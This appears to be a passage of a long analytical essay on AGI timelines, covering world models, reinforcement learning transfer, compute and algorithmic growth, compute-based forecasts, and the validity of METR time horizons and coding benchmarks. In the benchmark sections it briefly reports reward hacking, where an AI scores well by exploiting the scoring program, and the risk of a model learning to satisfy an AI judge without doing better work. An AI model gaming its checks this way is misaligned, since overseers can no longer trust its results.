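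Vafa and colleagues also gave Othello models a new task, deciding which player had more discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not. This supports the weak form of the belief, that learning to predict gives a model some knowledge it can use in new cases.

### What the training asks for

Small changes in training can greatly affect what a model learns. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and simple rules, for example that moving left undoes moving right. They trained models on 95% of the possible moves and tested them on the rest, which could all be deduced from the rules and the training moves. Models that saw every intermediate state did no better than chance on most rules. Hiding the intermediate states, so that models had to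 combine several moves internally, raised accuracy to 96% on three kinds of rule. Accuracy stayed near zero on a fourth kind, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

They found a similar effect in language models with up to four billion weights, which they trained on family relations from the database Wikidata, with the people renamed. One version of the training text named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera") and the other left her out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). The models answered questions about grandparents correctly about 1% of the time after training on the first version and 73% after the second. Part of this gain may come from a shortcut, because "parent's parent" nearly states the answer. Neither version taught the models to infer that if Dana's parent is Ines, then Ines's child is Dana.

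Longer chains of inference were harder. In the artificial worlds, one model was right 95% of the time when the answer followed directly from its training data, but only 49% of the time when it first had to infer another fact. Training on longer sequences of moves raised the second figure to 95%. These failures show that a model can predict its training data very well without learning the rules, but not that neural networks can't learn rules, since a developer who notices the problem can sometimes fix it.

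### Old abilities or new ones

If prediction leaves gaps, reinforcement learning might fill them, but researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only brings out existing ones. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure an ability. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is

1 − (1 − p)^k

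A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that the original models caught up with the ones trained by reinforcement learning once they had tens or hundreds of attempts. The training could produce this pattern by making most correct answers much more likely while making a few rare ones disappear.

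*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k also counts answers that are correct by luck. When the researchers also required correct reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models however many attempts they had.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by making simpler ones reliable. For example, if a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem about 60% of the time. Whether someone calls this a new ability or an improvement in ten old ones wouldn't change a forecast.

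The distinction matters more when a model never produces a correct answer, because reinforcement learning then has nothing to reward. Training on easier parts of the task may solve this, but only if somebody can identify those parts and check the model's answers.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better grid, with about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that the same would be true of any arrangement.

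OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction places n points in the plane so that at least n^(1 + δ) pairs are exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős had based his grid on the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems with more symmetries, and used known theorems from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist.

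The proof can't have come from the training text, because nobody had found it before. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so repeating expert opinion would not have led a model to disprove it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves. One of them, Arul Shankar, said that AI models could now have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

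The result is weaker evidence about whether prediction produces understanding. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't distinguish between what the model learned from text and what it learned in later training. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools were already known but hadn't been used on this problem. Several experts said a proof of the conjecture would have been more valuable than a counterexample, because it would probably have required new insights. People had also chosen the problem, as part of a collection of Erdős's questions.

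### Dropping the belief

If Sutskever is wrong and models rely entirely on shortcuts, forecasts that extrapolate time horizons or revenue would not change, because they start from what AI systems can do and don't depend on whether those systems understand anything. A model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time has the same time horizon even if it understands nothing.

Much of the recent progress also came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That progress would be evidence of what AI can do even if predicting text had taught models very little about the world, so a forecaster can give up the claim that prediction produces understanding without changing their predicted date for AGI.

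People who deny that models understand anything usually also expect them to fail outside the tasks they were trained on. This second belief does affect when AGI should be expected, and a forecaster can state it without mentioning understanding. AGI will arrive soon only if skills learned on tasks that a computer can check carry over to tasks that are hard to check, such as managing a project or choosing a research direction.

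How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves at the harder tasks. In an example with invented numbers, AI has a time horizon of 16 hours on checkable tasks at the end of 2026, and this horizon doubles every four months. A forecaster thinks AGI needs a horizon of 160 hours, or about a working month, on tasks that are hard to check.

| Horizon on hard-to-check tasks | Months to reach 160 hours | Date |
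|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, doubling every 4 months | 13 | Early 2028 |
| 1.6 hours, doubling every 4 months | 27 | Early 2029 |
| 1.6 hours, doubling every 8 months | 53 | Spring 2031 |
| 1.6 hours, doubling every 16 months | 106 | Autumn 2035 |

Starting ten times further behind adds only about a year to the timeline, but also improving at a quarter of the pace adds more than six further years, so the timeline is no longer short.

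### The evidence on transfer

The unit distance proof is some of the best 2026 evidence that skills carry over. Experts had to read the proof to confirm it, whereas reinforcement learning for mathematics has mostly used problems with short answers that a computer can check. If the model's training was like that, it learned to write long arguments partly by practising on problems where only the answer counted. The model also applied ideas from one field of mathematics to another. However, a proof is much easier to check than most work, because each step is either valid or not.

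Outside mathematics, o1 improved at legal reasoning without any apparent training in it, and METR found similar rates of progress on its messier tasks. METR's result is directly relevant to the pace in the table, though even its messier tasks are tidier than most jobs.

However, Detkov and Thomson's language models could learn a set of facts and still fail to draw simple conclusions from them. Those models were small, and the facts were about strangers, so the result may not apply to the largest systems. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) states that training on checkable answers works well in mathematics and coding but is hard to extend to open-ended tasks. Patel complains that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. This is only one person's experience, but it describes a large contrast in ability between the two tasks.

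This evidence makes some transfer likely but doesn't establish its pace. A controlled experiment could measure it. A lab would give several copies of one pretrained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, using only mathematics and code that a computer can check. Experts would then grade the copies on long tasks from other fields, without knowing which copy had done the work. Some of the tasks would need to have results that take months to appear, such as choosing which of several research projects to fund.

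If the time horizon on other tasks nearly doubled each time the horizon on checkable tasks did, the practical claim would be right and the first two rows of the table would apply. If the horizon on the other tasks hardly moved, forecasters should expect a much longer delay between AI that can write a lab's code and AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. Comparing models already on sale can't show which is true, because their developers may have trained them on the other tasks too.

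That kind of training is also a second route to AGI. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* proposes training a model to judge open-ended answers, so that its judgements can replace a computer check. If such judges became reliable enough, labs could train directly on work that is hard to check, and a short timeline would depend much less on transfer. But a model could learn to write answers that the judge rates highly without getting better at the work.

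## Whether compute and algorithmic progress keep growing

Larger models, longer reinforcement learning runs and AI judges for open-ended work all take compute. Most short timelines therefore depend on labs continuing to get more chips and researchers continuing to find ways to do more with each one, at least for a few more years.

### Chips, money and power

Most of the growth rates below come from *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The figures for individual companies come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the figure for algorithms is one Epoch AI researcher's best guess.

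| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5x since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x) |
| Cost of training | 3.5x |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5x since 2024, about 6x in 2023 |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 3.3x since August 2024 |
| Compute spending | 4x at Anthropic, 3x at OpenAI |
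| Algorithmic efficiency | 10x (80% interval 2x to 50x) |

Training compute has grown mainly because labs spend more. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, so compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three quarters of that growth. If training budgets stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, and a thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of about four.

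The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The computing power sold each quarter now doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Leading labs' compute has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. If chips keep improving at their current rate, Anthropic's spending growth multiplies its compute by about six each year, and OpenAI's by about 4.5. Labs can't keep increasing their share this quickly for long, because a lab that started with a tenth of the world's AI compute and doubled its share every year would have all of it in a little over three years.

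Money is another limit. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year, 25 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn now. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres, are also running short of cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to pay for further growth.

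AI computing draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York state. The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt each, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Much of the compute labs will use in 2028 must therefore already be under construction or in planning. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at today's largest site. If the recent trend continued, the largest site would have the equivalent of about six million by then. Epoch AI still thinks the main trends look set to continue through 2030.

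### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than chip sales. Across the studies that Epoch AI reviewed, the error ranges for yearly efficiency gains run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The reviewer's best guess was tenfold, but he or she warned that it might change from day to day.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it, and see how quickly the training compute they needed fell. Few models have both known training compute and comparable scores, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

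The alternative is to fit a statistical model to compute, ability and release date. In one of his own papers, the reviewer assumed that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, pointed out that this assumption could bias the result badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

Several estimates of algorithmic progress cluster around three- or fourfold a year, including three that Byrnes collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. But most largely miss gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, because labs publish little about how much compute those stages use. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model's ability might fall 60-fold a year. One commenter there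 thought 60-fold was too high but threefold too low. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, since a developer can train a new model on the outputs of an older one.

Uncertainty about how fast algorithms have improved hardly matters for some forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI after one more jump as large as the last, which took four years. If algorithms improved faster than the forecaster thought, the last jump used more effective compute than they thought, and so will the next. But effective compute is also growing faster than they thought, so the next jump still takes four years if that growth rate holds. If a forecaster instead bases the compute requirement on something else, such as the human brain, the requirement stays the same, and every upward revision of algorithmic progress brings the forecast date closer.

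### Dating AGI by a compute requirement

The basic calculation is short. If AGI needs R units of effective compute, the largest training run today uses C, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

T = log(R/C) / log(g)

An error in R adds or subtracts a fixed number of years. If g is 10, a tenfold error in R changes the wait by one year. An error in g lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally, so it matters most when the requirement is far away.

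Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the best-known forecast of this kind. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes her method. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. She reduced this figure each year to allow for better algorithms, and worked out when somebody could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips and growing budgets. She averaged several biological comparisons because nobody knew which was right. The most extreme counted all the computation done by animal brains throughout evolution. Her median estimate was about 2050.

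Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) is based on prediction error instead of the brain. It estimates the compute needed to train a language model whose writing a judge couldn't distinguish from a person's over a given length, such as that of a scientific paper. Let e be the model's average error per word above the lowest error possible. Each word gives an ideal judge about e units of evidence, so the length of text the judge needs to be confident is proportional to 1/e. Measurements on language models suggest that e falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. Making the required text ten times as long therefore takes millions of times as much training compute, so the required length is one of the most important inputs. The method also has to allow for human judges noticing less than an ideal one.

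Of these models, the Direct Approach relies most on the belief that prediction produces understanding, because it assumes that an AI that can write like an expert can do an expert's work. Epoch AI regarded the result as an upper limit, since AI might do the work without imitating people so closely.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model of 2023 started from Cotra's approach but had AI take over work gradually. In his central estimate, going from automating 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. As AI takes over tasks, it attracts investment and helps with research on chips and software, so effective compute grows faster. The model originally predicted full automation around 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's median with newer data is in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

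Epoch AI's GATE, a model of AI and the whole economy, predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. It has the same loop from investment to compute to automation, but it calculates spending instead of assuming a trend. In each period, the model divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI, in the way that most benefits an average household. Rapid expansion of chip production raises costs steeply. Epoch AI has software efficiency S grow at the rate

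growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

before it applies an upper limit. Here I is investment in software research, θ is a constant fitted to present growth, φ sets how much harder ideas become to find, and λ sets how well research effort can be added in parallel. The share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective training compute, between a lower threshold and full automation. The date therefore depends heavily on where full automation is placed on that scale, and on how quickly investment can buy the compute to get there.

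Sarma and colleagues report that most compute-based models now predict AGI in the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to test these models as severely as climate models are tested. The recent history of biological anchors suggests why such testing is needed.

### Why the older dates were late

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) found that Cotra had been roughly right about spending and chip prices, but that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, compared with 1.3 times in her forecast. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for about three quarters of the error in the growth rate.

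The low figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can improve performance on a narrow task with a clear benchmark more easily than they can improve the broad abilities that matter for AGI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Alexander thinks the figure was too low because matching AlexNet was an old, easy target with few gains left, while progress at the frontier was much faster.

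The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. Alexander describes the forecast as covering about 12 orders of magnitude. By the formula, that takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, those rates give dates in the early 2040s and around 2032. (Cotra's own calculation was more complicated.) The choice of anchor mattered little by comparison. Alexander says that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that has to plan over hours or days, would barely have changed Cotra's result.

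Davidson's model is different, because its requirement mattered at least as much as its growth rate. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* changed the two separately:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | Around 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| AI could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks in 2024 | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The second change lowers the compute requirement. If AI could already do 2.5% of the tasks, full automation had to be closer than Davidson thought, so the estimate of the compute it needed fell about 5,000-fold. Growing 5,000-fold would take nine years at the original model's rate of 2.5 times a year, but three and a half at the updated rate of 12 times a year. An error in the requirement therefore shifts the forecast date more when growth is slow.

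Alexander cites a recalculation of Davidson's model that gives 2030, and he attributes that date to Epoch AI's growth figures. The table suggests that growth alone doesn't move the date that far. The rest of the change comes from the 2.5%, which is a guess. The update's author considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data.

Some critics think the method was at fault. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that averaging several estimates works only if the process that produced them is sound, and that counting the brain activity of worms during evolution suggests it wasn't. It also argues that models which think for longer broke the scaling pattern Cotra relied on. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. A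 commenter replied that longer thinking gave roughly two years of progress at almost no cost, but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. That would make it a one-off gain with little effect on the long-run calculation.

Cotra may also have settled on a date because it seemed respectable. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result reasonable. Alexander doubted this, because she had relied on almost the only study available. The reader answered that when Cotra later moved her date earlier, she listed about five changes to the model, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So she could have reached an earlier date in other ways. The exchange doesn't show whether expectations influenced her date, but the same suspicion applies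 equally to current models, whose dates also agree with what people in the field already expect.

Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast made at the start of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, had criticised the report's model for entering growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. The 80% interval for algorithmic progress still spans a factor of 25, so a model that uses a single number today would have the same flaw. The new figure could also be too high.

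### A thousandfold gain with less compute

How much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AGI depends on whether algorithms keep improving without more compute. In a simple timeline model, METR's Thomas Kwa assumes compute growth of 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and software efficiency growth of fivefold a year in January 2026. His compute figure is close to the growth in chip sales and well below the growth in the largest training runs. Multiplied together, the two rates give 13-fold annual growth in effective compute.

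Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute than labs have now. In orders of magnitude, that is about half to two-thirds of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, by Aschenbrenner's estimate.

| Compute | Software | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.6x a year | Grows 5x a year | 2.7 |
| Frozen | Grows 5x a year | 4.3 |
| Frozen | Slows to 2x a year | 10 |

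Freezing compute would delay the gain by less than two years if software research carries on as before, and by more than seven if software progress slows to one doubling a year. Starting from the end of 2026, the gain would arrive in 2029 without a freeze, in 2031 with a freeze alone, and at the end of 2036 with both a freeze and slower software progress. Only the 2036 date is clearly incompatible with a short timeline.

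The slowdown might be worse than that. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some of the best past ideas brought large gains only at scale. An equation like GATE's, with compute for experiments in place of investment, describes the extreme case in which compute is the only input to research. If compute then stays fixed, software efficiency after t years is

A(t) = (1 + β × r × t)^(1/β)

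where r is the initial growth rate (about 1.61 for fivefold growth a year) and β plays the role of φ, setting how much harder each further gain becomes. Kwa allows β to lie between 0.3 and 1. At 0.3 the thousandfold gain takes 14 years, at 0.5 it takes 38, and at 1 it takes more than 600. These figures leave out any increase in research labour, whether from people or AI. Whether extra labour can make up for missing experiments therefore matters far more to the date than the exact growth rate of chips.

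### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same extreme assumption to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is compute for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, algorithmic progress depends on experiments and on how hard further ideas are to find. The second equation leaves out researchers, on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck, so it rules out a software-only singularity from the start.

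The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles down only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of A becomes λ/β times that of E. Algorithmic progress is then a by-product of growth in compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a lab's research compute, the result is

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for each 1% increase in training compute. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that s was constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

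The researchers tested whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family used nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. After they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training compute, a single value of s, about 0.45, explained 95% of the variation. With that value, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon nearly three times as long. The largest models still fell slightly below the fitted line, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

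In OpenAI's spending projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A forecast based on these projections puts a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The 80% horizon is shorter at any given time, so it is further from one month when the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues also checked two of their assumptions. Adding human researchers hardly changes the result. With rough figures for OpenAI, halving compute growth then lowers the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But if s declines as models get larger, as the Llama and Qwen results weakly suggest, the delays become much longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

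The check on researchers assumes that OpenAI's staff grow 1.6-fold a year, but effective labour could grow much faster if AI can do research, which makes the check less reassuring. Progress since the paper also fits the model imperfectly. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely explanation. This makes a fixed link between training compute and progress harder to defend, though it doesn't refute the model, because the model counts all research compute.

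The delays the paper estimates also depend on its starting trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. A faster trend would pass more milestones before the slowdown. If the horizon doubled every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early 2026, it would reach a working month by about the middle of 2027, and OpenAI's projected slowdown would come too late to delay that milestone.

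### Which dates a slowdown would move

Suppose a milestone is due in year T, and from year s onwards progress falls to a fraction k of its former speed. The delay is

(T − s) × (1/k − 1)

If progress halves in speed at the start of 2029, a milestone due at the end of 2028 is unaffected, one due at the end of 2030 slips by two years, and one due at the end of 2034 slips by six. Forecasts for 2027 or 2028 therefore require the trends to last only a year or two, and data centres already under construction cover much of that time. A median of 2030 depends much more on the trends continuing, because even a two-year delay would make it too late to count as short.

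People with long timelines often rely more on trends continuing than people with short ones do. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 because it needs much more compute must assume that labs can keep paying for it for another 14 years.

Labs could keep expanding their largest training runs for a while even if their total compute grew more slowly. In a comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, its author cites estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. A lab in that position could make its largest run several times bigger by giving up other work, including the experiments that algorithmic progress depends on.

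A financial crash could end the growth sooner. Alexander argued in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that this would probably delay AI by only a year or two. He reasoned that Google or another rich company could buy failed rivals' data centres cheaply and hire their researchers, and that Nvidia would accept lower profits rather than stop selling chips. A reader objected that nobody would then build new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stop growing.

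Even if yearly additions of computing power stopped growing, total compute would keep growing, but more slowly. When additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If additions then stayed at the latest year's level and the old chips kept running, total compute would grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third.

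## Whether benchmark scores measure real ability

Growth in compute brings AGI closer only if the resulting abilities are useful in real work. Forecasters often judge this from METR's chart of time horizons, which shows only how AI performs on a collection of software tasks that a computer can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting the chart on social media, often to suggest the broader conclusion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

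### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. Most tasks get about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so successes of two hours and eight hours count as four hours.

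METR then runs the AI six times on every task. It checks suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Finally, it fits the logistic curve from the background section and reads off the 50% and 80% horizons. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

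Some of METR's human completion times are doubtful. ErnestScribbler found that horizons would be 28 to 47% longer if METR also accounted for failed human attempts. With a doubling time of four months, that difference equals only one or two months of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

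The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. Many of the changes fixed confusing instructions or scoring that an AI could exploit. When METR remeasured 14 models, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper.

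| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR kept its old figures for the earliest models, so the top row didn't change. A horizon of 16 hours would grow to a working year of 2,000 hours in 38 months if it doubled every 165 days, in 30 months if it doubled every 131 days, and in 20 months if it doubled every 89 days. A forecaster's choice of starting year therefore matters about as much as METR's change of tasks.

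### Running out of long tasks

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Once a model completes nearly every task, there is little data on where its success rate falls to 50%, so METR has to extend the curve past its longest tasks. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20, and had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Version 1.1 narrowed the interval to between about three and 12 hours, but the intervals for newer models were soon wide again.

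Long tasks are hard to add to a benchmark. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, so timing people on 100 such tasks would take about eight working years. Also, few real tasks of that length are self-contained.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so the week-long figure is less certain than the figures for older, weaker models.

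The update also helps answer a doubt about the trend since 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Leading models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons may have grown faster than their abilities. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, yet horizon growth doesn't seem to have slowed since models passed that range. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and a working week is 2.9 doublings longer, which works out to about one doubling every four months. However, the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

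### Faulty tests and unusable code

SWE-bench Verified used to be the standard test of AI coding. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Nobody can correct a score without knowing how large each effect is. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which should at least make models less likely to see them in training.

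Code can also pass every test and still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who run a software project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, objecting to poor quality and to code that broke the project's conventions. The coding company Cognition designed its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) around this problem, and grades each change on whether a maintainer would accept it into the project.

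Some simple algebra shows how much this could matter for time horizons. Suppose maintainers accept a fraction m of the work that passes the tests, however long the task. The task length at which AI produces acceptable work with probability q is then

h × (m/q − 1)^(1/b)

where h is the measured 50% horizon and b is the steepness of METR's curve. If b is 1 and maintainers accept 80% of the work, the real 50% horizon is 0.6 of the measured one. If they accept 60%, it is 0.2. If they accept only half, it is zero, because AI can't produce acceptable work half the time at any length.

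That last case is too harsh, because maintainers also reject some code written by people, and an AI can revise its work after a reviewer complains. The algebra shows that if m stays the same, the real horizon remains a fixed fraction of the measured one, so it doubles just as quickly. If m rises as models improve, real ability grows faster than the scores.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results looked substantially worse when people judged the whole work than when a program scored it. It also found that time horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between fields, although they have grown exponentially in other fields too.

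Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the tests of judgement in the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are failures at work that AI research requires. However, a test on which every model scores zero can't show whether models are getting closer to passing.

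*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index may well rank models correctly, but a top score doesn't mean that a model can do the job.

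OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of about two hours, which is about a twentieth of the working week in METR's update.

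The gap looks even larger in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons at 80% success. For the same models, METR's trend implied a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google observed. For the best model on 1 September, the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculated was 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's 80% horizon was therefore about 12 minutes. According to Naam, it also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

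The comparison has weaknesses. Naam extrapolated his figures for METR's trend from ECI scores rather than measuring them. Critics also pointed out that real work includes impossible tasks, which reduce the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. In the formula above, if b is 1 and 15% of tasks are impossible, m is 0.85. The 50% horizon then falls by 30%, while the 80% horizon falls by three quarters, from 0.25h to about 0.06h. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore account for part of the gap, even if AI did as well on the remaining tasks as METR's results suggest. Four months is also only about one doubling, which is too short to establish a slower trend.

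### What AI does to developers' speed

Benchmarks test AI without people, so another check is whether AI makes people faster. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the best models at the time already had a time horizon of about an hour. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to be wary of lab staff's estimates of their own speed-up.

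In METR's next results, from February 2026, developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 0.84 times in the 2025 result. Lifland and colleagues note that METR thought the new figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

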